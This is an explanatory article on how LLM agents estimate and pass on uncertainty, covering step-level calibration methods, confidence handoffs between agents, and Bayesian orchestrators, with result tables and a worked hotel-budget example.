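A task can also succeed even if some steps go wrong. Misreading a hotel's star rating doesn't matter if the traveller asked only about price, and an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. In ALFWorld, however, the Qwen agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal after 60% of first errors but completed only 10% of the tasks in which it had made an error. The study attributes this to the steps spent undoing the damage. The agent's average confidence in the action that caused the first error was 86%.

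For these reasons, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that confidence at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, not whether the step is correct. Many tasks have several valid routes, so there may be no single correct step to compare with. The target is

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where cₜ is the confidence at step t, Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds, and hₜ is the record so far.

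### Carrying uncertainty along a sequence of steps

Two earlier methods combine uncertainty from every step instead of looking only at the last one. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step i an uncertainty Uᵢ, based on its token probabilities, and a weight Wᵢ. The uncertainty of a run with N steps is

U = √[(1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²].

Squaring gives a very uncertain step more influence than it would have in an ordinary average. If four steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and weights of 1, the ordinary average is 0.30, but this formula gives 0.46. Doubling the last step's weight raises the score to 0.90. The score is useful for ranking runs by risk, but it is not a probability of failure.

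The weights depend on how far the work has drifted from the question and how well each tool result fits the action that produced it. A statistical model uses these two measures to infer whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off. The model learns from hand-labelled examples, which are expensive to produce.

The benefit varied. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, SAUP reached an AUROC of 0.783 with Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.629 for the formula without weights and 0.610 for the best method based on a single step. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, SAUP reached 0.778 with GPT-4o, and the best single-step method reached 0.772. Giving later steps more weight did better than both, at 0.797.

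Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. If x is the task and yₜ is the decision at step t, then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

summing over the earlier steps i. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information. The first term is the uncertainty that remains once all the earlier decisions are known. The sum is what the step inherits from them.

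Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two hotels and then always looks up the price of the one it chose. Before the run starts, there is one bit of uncertainty about which price it will look up. All of that uncertainty is inherited from the first step, because the second step is certain once the hotel is chosen. A method that measured only the second step's own uncertainty would find none.

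Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp estimates it from ten complete runs, with ten sampled decisions at every step. A five-step task therefore needs about 500 sampled decisions. The more the samples at one step differ, the more uncertainty the next step inherits.

Across five models, including GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-V3, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771 on computer tasks and 0.628 on StrategyQA. The best simpler method, also calculated from the repeated runs, reached 0.748 and 0.593. The gains are small, and UProp is too slow for many live systems. Uncertainty about a decision can also be harmless, since the two hotels in the example might suit the traveller equally well.

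### Learning from the whole record

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use completed runs to learn how uncertainty should combine, instead of specifying this in advance. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), calculates 48 features from a run's token probabilities. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what happens at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A formula of the same form as Alves and Vermeersch's classifier then converts the features into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48 features, and another drops those that add little.

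The formula has few parameters, so it can learn from a few hundred runs. With 100 to 400 runs, it did better and varied less than neural networks trained on the same data. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer ones have since overtaken. These are results for the smaller version on three of the eight tests:

| Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, HTC |
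|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the hardest questions, calibration improved much more than ranking did. This would happen if the agents failed most of those questions and HTC gave nearly every run a low score. On SimpleQA, recalibrating the last step's token probabilities gave a calibration error of 0.071, almost the same as HTC's, but ranked runs less well (0.698).

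The most useful single feature usually came from the first or last step, but the best combination of features depended on the task. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, which also requires looking up facts. One trained on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE itself, but its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the HLE-trained calibrator. It had probably learned which runs were riskier but not how often such runs fail on harder questions.

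Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven of the tests and applied it to the eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. The general calibrator had a lower calibration error than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but it was worse at ranking runs, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686.

### Which signals held up in a later comparison?

In August 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested simpler signals that a system can use while a task is running. After each step, the agent stated its confidence in that step and estimated its chance of completing the task. The study compared these estimates with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone. It didn't test HTC, or SAUP and UProp, which need trained weights or repeated runs.

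The agents answered 300 HotpotQA questions, in about three steps each, or did ALFWorld chores. The table gives the calibration error followed by the AUROC, comparing the estimates after every step with the final outcome:

| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
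| The same, recalibrated | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | under 0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

No signal did best in every case. In ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the agents' own forecasts, because successful runs usually finish early and failing ones continue toward the 50-step limit. The product of step confidences ranked runs better than the stated chance of success in all three columns, even though it isn't a valid probability. In ALFWorld, this may be partly because the product shrinks with every step, so it also reflects the step number.

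Llama's forecasts of success tended to be higher in runs that failed, so ranking runs by them was worse than ranking at random. Recalibration reduced its calibration error almost to zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same estimate, about 11%.

On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but had a higher calibration error (0.248). Its stated confidence still ranked runs by likelihood of success better than the step number did, which was no better than guessing on such short tasks.

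All four agents were overconfident late in a task, which was the most consistent finding. Over the first ten steps in ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low on average. Over the last ten possible steps, it was 42 points too high. Its confidence in individual steps was too low throughout, so raising or lowering both estimates together late in a task would make one of them worse.

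An average over all steps can hide this change because the early and late errors partly cancel. On HotpotQA, recalibrating Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts with one rule for all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A system that uses confidence to decide when to stop or ask for help therefore needs to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

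## Where should uncertainty be recorded, and how should it be passed on?

An estimate of uncertainty helps only if it reaches a part of the system that can act on it. Suppose the travel model in the Lisbon example assigns a 55% chance to a total of €510 and a 45% chance to €522, because the room price may or may not include the city tax. In dollars, the totals are $591.60 and $605.52, so the hotel fits the $600 budget only if the lower total is right. But the request was for a price, so the travel model returns €510, just as it would have if it had assigned that total a 99% chance. The orchestrator treats the price as settled and replies that the hotel fits the budget.

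### Confidence laundering

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where an agent turns an uncertain decision into an output that doesn't show the uncertainty, such as a search query or a completed form, and the next part of the system trusts that output more than it should. In their example, an agent chooses between three search queries. It sends the first query whether it gives the three probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% or 36%, 34% and 30%, so the search engine receives the same text either way.

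The recipient can still judge whether the query looks sensible. But a judgement based only on the query must be the same in both cases, so the recipient can't use it to tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues propose sending some of the first model's internal states along with its output. These states may reflect a close choice between alternatives that doesn't show in the text. A small classifier could turn them into a risk score, or the system could convert them into a few extra inputs for the next model. The most direct option is to pass on part of the internal state itself.

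To test how much doubt each kind of message preserves, they had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer HotpotQA questions using web search. They ran each question 20 times and labelled it uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A predictor then had to recover the label from the message:

| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence-like score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
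| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal states preserved the most information, but a number could also convey the uncertainty. The labels came from the measured spread of the 20 answers, so a message containing that measurement would have scored almost perfectly. Internal states have the advantage of predicting the spread without 20 runs.

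The accuracy figures also need a baseline. By one definition in the study, about 79% of the questions were highly uncertain. If the test used similar labels, always predicting "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as using the written description. The test measured only whether the predictor could detect uncertainty, not whether a second agent gave better answers.

Internal states have practical drawbacks too. People can't read them, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when someone needs to inspect the system. The developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely provide for their hosted models. The sender and recipient also have to be compatible, because one model can't use another's internal numbers without a trained translation between them.

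### Passing on several answers

The problem is older than language-model agents. Earlier language-processing systems often worked in stages. One might find the names in a sentence, the next might work out its grammar, and a third might use both to answer a question. Each stage usually passed on only its best analysis, so an early mistake affected every later stage.

*Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) treated the whole pipeline as one probability model. Each stage drew an analysis at random, with more likely analyses drawn more often, and passed it to the next stage. After many runs, the system chose the final answer that came up most often. This improved results on both tasks tested, working out who did what to whom in a sentence and deciding whether one text implies another.

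The hotel search shows why this can help. Suppose the travel model gives the total a 40% chance of being €510, a 35% chance of being €522 and a 25% chance of being €528, depending on the tax. The most likely total fits the budget, but there is a 60% chance that the true total doesn't. If the system samples 100 totals with these probabilities and checks each against the limit, about 60 will exceed it.

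Any model can read a sampled answer, so this method avoids the compatibility problem of internal states. But every later stage has to run once per sample, and sampling can't reveal a mistake that the first model makes every time.

### Five places to hold uncertainty

A developer could keep the doubt about the tax in any of five places, each with different information available:

| Place | What it can know | What it can't know |
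|---|---|---|
| Inside the specialist | Which answers it considered and how close the choice was | Whether other specialists agree, and often whether the doubt matters to the user |
| Attached to the message | Whatever the specialist can express about its doubt | Any mistake the specialist didn't suspect |
| A belief kept by the orchestrator | The user's request, all the reports and each specialist's record | Doubts and shared sources that the reports leave out |
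| An ordinary program outside the models | Which calls failed, which quotations match their sources and which answers agree | Whether the evidence is complete or really answers the question |
| The answer shown to a person | The person's own knowledge and how much a mistake would matter to them | How the system reached the answer, unless the reply explains it |

Only the travel model can detect that its choice was close. But it may not have access to the budget, so it can't determine whether a €12 difference matters. The orchestrator does have the budget, so it could safely ignore the doubt if the limit were $650, but should look up the tax if the limit were $600. The travel model therefore has to report to the orchestrator that its choice was close.

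*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), points out that later checks on a system can't restore uncertainty that is lost at a handoff. It also works best to record uncertainty in more than one place. For example, a program can confirm that €170 appears on the booking page, while the travel model's output flags uncertainty about what the figure includes.

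### Training agents to send and use confidence

In October 2026, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether attaching a probability to each report improves a team's answers. In their system, MASCAL, each agent writes an answer and then a short analysis of how reliable it is. The system calculates a confidence from the scores the model gives to two marker tokens, H and L:

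c = σ(z_H − z_L),

where z_H and z_L are the scores and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for H gives 88%.

Training rewards right answers and accurate confidence separately. The confidence reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another part of the training adjusts the probability directly to match outcomes.

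The agents also learn to use the confidence they receive. The first agent finishes training before the second starts, so the second practises on the first agent's real reports, including wrong ones. The researchers measure how much the probability of each token in the second agent's output changes when they hide the first agent's confidence. Training gives more weight to the tokens whose probability changes most.

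Fan and colleagues tested three arrangements with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025:

- In a sequential handoff, one agent answers part of a question and a second uses its report to answer the whole.
- In report fusion, two agents answer the same part and a third combines their reports.
- In answer review, one agent answers the whole question and a second keeps or revises the answer.

The first two used questions that require evidence from several documents and allowed three searches per question. Answer review used logic and maths problems. The researchers also replaced the confidence in each of the trained system's reports with either a note that it was unavailable or a random number.

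| Arrangement | Trained single agent | Trained team without confidence | MASCAL | MASCAL, confidence hidden | MASCAL, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential handoff | 50.5% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Report fusion | 50.5% | 54.8% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Answer review, logic | 71.5% | 73.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Answer review, maths | 72.8% | 72.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

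In the sequential handoff, splitting the question without passing on confidence did worse than using a single agent, while MASCAL did 8.5 points better than the single agent. Hiding the confidence number removed most of MASCAL's advantage over the ordinary team, both in this handoff and in report fusion, so the recipients were clearly using it. They also searched more when a report had low confidence.

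Hiding the number made little difference in answer review, so most of the gain there probably came from other parts of the training. A reviewer can often judge a maths solution by reading it. But random numbers lowered accuracy more than hiding the number did, especially in maths, so a bad number can be worse than none if the recipient has learned to rely on it.

MASCAL also did better than two earlier methods that pass on confidence. In the sequential handoff, those methods reached 46.8% and 49.8% accuracy, about the same as the team that passed on no confidence. One of them, DMAD, trains agents to state their confidence in words. When Fan and colleagues replaced MASCAL's calculated probability with a stated one, its accuracy fell to 50.0%.

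The advantage was smaller on longer chains, which the training didn't include. With two handoffs, MASCAL got 37.9% of questions right and the ordinary trained team got 32.4%. With three, they got 20.2% and 17.2%. A warning that a report is doubtful doesn't supply the right answer, and the second agent may not be able to find it.

Confidence in the final answer was more useful for deciding which answers to accept than for correcting the others. The most confident 20% of answers were between 86% and 97% accurate, depending on the task. Running another round of searches on the least confident 20% raised overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

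All the agents in these tests started from the same model, and the training used questions with known answers. The results don't show whether a recipient could learn to use confidence from a mix of unfamiliar specialists.

### Calculating confidence from checked evidence

A program can also calculate confidence without asking the model for it. *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Knafou, Mottin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did this in a competition where entrants answered questions about films and gave a confidence for each answer.

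Their system used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to search about two million passages. To use a fact, the model had to record a claim and quote the passage that supported it. A program outside the model checked that the quotation was in the passage, and used two small language models to check that it supported the claim. The program normally accepted an answer only after it had verified claims from at least two passages, or one claim with very strong support. It then calculated a confidence score from the verified claims.

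The system made three or four passes at each question. Each pass excluded from its search the passages that earlier passes had found, so it had to look for new evidence.

Knafou and colleagues tried several ways of combining the passes. The first two rows below are official entries, and the researchers scored the other two themselves after the competition:

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence in right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers |
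|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 90.6% | 81% | 84% |
| Most confident answer from all passes | 92.2% | 85% | 65% |
| Model reviews all passes and states its own confidence | 93.8% | 94% | 83% |
| Program counts independent agreement between passes | 93.8% | 79% | 38% |

The most confident answer from all passes ranked 6th of 25 entries for accuracy but 13th for confidence. First-pass confidence didn't help find mistakes, since it was slightly higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

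One reason is that an answer may not follow from its supporting claims, even when those claims are verified. When asked which food the fictional killer Hannibal Lecter is associated with, the system answered "fava beans" with 100% confidence. The expected answer was liver with Chianti, and the system's evidence quoted the full line, which mentions liver, fava beans and Chianti.

Questions that asked for a count caused a different problem. Every claim behind a pass's total could be true even if the pass had missed some items, and the program had no way to check for missing items. On four questions the passes disagreed about the number, and each time one pass had the correct count but the system chose a different one.

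In the last row of the table, the program set the confidence to 100% if at least two passes reached the same answer independently, 50% if several passes gave answers but no two agreed independently, and 0% if only one pass gave an answer. A pass that took its answer from an earlier pass counted as 0.35 of a vote and didn't count as independent agreement.

These rules separated right from wrong answers much better, but the evidence for them is weak. Knafou and colleagues designed them after studying the errors on the same 64 questions, and each row had only four to six wrong answers. The method also requires several passes, which cost about four times as much as one.

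### A belief kept by the orchestrator

In *Position* (May 2026), Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues argued that an orchestrator should keep a running probability for whatever it needs to judge, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. The specialists can be ordinary language models. A separate control layer treats their reports as evidence, updates the probability with Bayes' rule, and chooses the next action based on the result.

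Suppose the orchestrator wants to know whether the Lisbon hotel offers free cancellation, and starts with a probability of 0.5. A specialist that is right 80% of the time, whatever the true answer is, says yes. The new probability is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A second specialist with the same reliability also says yes. If its errors are independent of the first specialist's, the probability becomes

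(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

If the second specialist only repeats the first one's answer, it will say yes whenever the first does, whether or not the hotel offers free cancellation. Its report adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.8. An orchestrator that raised it to 0.94 would be overconfident, even though it had estimated each specialist's reliability correctly.

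Many cases fall between these two, for example when specialists share some sources. Papamarkou and colleagues allow for this by giving each report a weight:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × p(z | y)^α.

Here y is a possible answer, z is the report, and p(z | y) is the chance of receiving that report if y is true. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The report counts in full when its weight α is 1 and has no effect at 0. If the second report has a weight of 0.5, the probability in the example rises to 0.89.

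The weights can also reflect each specialist's past performance. One formula in the paper lowers a specialist's weight as its prediction errors add up. But the formula doesn't divide by the number of predictions, so it would also penalise a specialist that the orchestrator consults often. The orchestrator also has to compare specialists' results on the same cases to find out whether two of them fail together, because separate records for each specialist can't show this.

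### When is another report worth the cost?

The orchestrator can calculate whether to consult another specialist if it has the probability that its current answer is right and the cost of each outcome. Suppose a wrong reply costs $10, and asking a person costs $2.50 and always gives the right answer. If the current answer has a 0.8 probability of being right, replying immediately has an expected cost of 0.2 × $10, or $2.00, which is less than the cost of asking a person.

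A second independent report would say yes 68% of the time, raising the probability to 0.94, and no 32% of the time, lowering it to 0.5. The best plan is to reply after a yes and ask a person after a no. The expected cost, before paying for the report, is then

0.68 × 0.059 × $10 + 0.32 × $2.50 = $0.40 + $0.80 = $1.20.

The second report is therefore worth up to $0.80. If it only repeats the first report, it is worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if the orchestrator couldn't ask a person, because the orchestrator would have to guess after a "no", and the expected cost would again be $2.00.

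A program should probably do this arithmetic, since having the exact odds didn't reliably help the models in Chu and Huang's tests.

The probabilities are hard to obtain because a specialist's written report doesn't include how likely that report would be if each possible answer were true. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning this from past tasks with known outcomes, such as code that passed or failed its tests. But many requests have no such outcome, and the estimates can become outdated when the tasks or the specialists change. Calculating the value of a long sequence of possible calls is also usually impractical, so Papamarkou and colleagues recommend approximations such as looking one step ahead.

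They accept that ordinary prompting may be enough for short tasks where mistakes have minor consequences and are easy to correct. They expect a Bayesian controller to be more useful when tasks are long, mistakes have serious consequences and many tools are available. But they present their examples as starting points for design, so their paper doesn't show that such a controller would outperform an ordinary orchestrator.

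### What should a message carry besides a number?

An accurate number can still mislead if the recipient misunderstands what it refers to. The travel model might report 90% confidence that it copied the room price correctly, and the orchestrator might treat this as a 90% chance that the hotel fits the budget. Xia and colleagues describe several versions of this problem. For example, a system may treat confidence in one retrieved passage as confidence in the whole answer, or use a score meant to help a developer find problems to decide whether to accept an answer.

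In the Lisbon case, a more useful report could contain the following:

| Item | Example | What the orchestrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and the claim the confidence refers to | €510 in total, with a 55% chance that this includes the tax | Avoid treating the total as confirmed |
| Alternatives | €522 if the tax is extra | Test both totals against the budget |
| Sources | The hotel's booking page, opened today | Open the page or look for a second source |
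| Failed attempts | The city's tax page blocked the visit | Find the tax rate somewhere else |
| Shared origins | Two travel sites copied their price from the booking page | Count all three as one source |

Alternatives are useful because the specialist often can't know which ones matter. Ao and colleagues' chains of agents did better when they passed on a probability for every option. But a full list of options exists only for some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions.

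Reports of failed attempts help the orchestrator distinguish a search that found no tax from one that never reached the relevant page. Specialists in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments didn't always report their failed attempts.

A system that doesn't track which results share an origin can count the same evidence twice. This happened in one of Knafou and colleagues' official entries, which added up the confidence of every submission for an answer. One pass submitted a wrong answer twice, first with a confidence of 77.1 and then with 100. The program had rejected the first submission for lack of evidence but still included it in the total, so the wrong answer beat a right one that another pass had submitted once with a confidence of 100.

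A list of sources can reveal that two reports used the same page, but not correlated failures that come from the models' training.

The recipient also has to use the information. The models in Yang and colleagues' tests largely ignored reliability labels, while Fan and colleagues got a much larger response by training the recipient. Where training isn't possible, a program could enforce a simple rule, such as checking any price whose alternative values fall on both sides of the budget.

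A report can save the orchestrator's context by including only the details that might change the decision, along with the location of the full record.

### Which of these designs have researchers tested?

In an April 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues found that research on uncertainty is most developed for single models. This research includes methods that estimate uncertainty from token probabilities or internal states and use it to decide when to stop generating text or how much computation to use.

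There is a moderate amount of work on passing uncertainty between parts of a system. Much of it is about routing, such as sending a question to a stronger model when a cheaper model has low confidence, or asking for clarification when a tool's inputs are ambiguous. Other systems let debating agents share their confidence so that each can decide how much weight to give the others. These studies cover only parts of the design that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, in which the orchestrator holds a belief that it updates as it works.

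Most of the studies measured how good an uncertainty estimate was at the point where the system produced it, but not whether the next part understood it and acted on it appropriately. There is also no general theory of when calibrated estimates stay calibrated after a system combines them or passes them on. MASCAL, which appeared six months after the survey, tested more of the process by training both the sender and the recipient and then changing the number the sender passed to the recipient.

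The survey found the least evidence about what happens when uncertainty reaches people and organisations. Some studies show that expressing doubt in plain language can reduce overreliance on AI and improve people's accuracy. It is less clear whether people come to trust the stated uncertainty too much, or how to present several doubts at once. Organisations have little guidance on how recorded uncertainty should affect decisions such as whether to approve a system.

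In the Lisbon case, the doubt is simple enough for the reply to state in full. It could say that the room costs €510, that the booking page may not include the city tax, and that the tax would put the stay $5.52 over the limit. The traveller might know whether the tax applies, or might not mind paying it.
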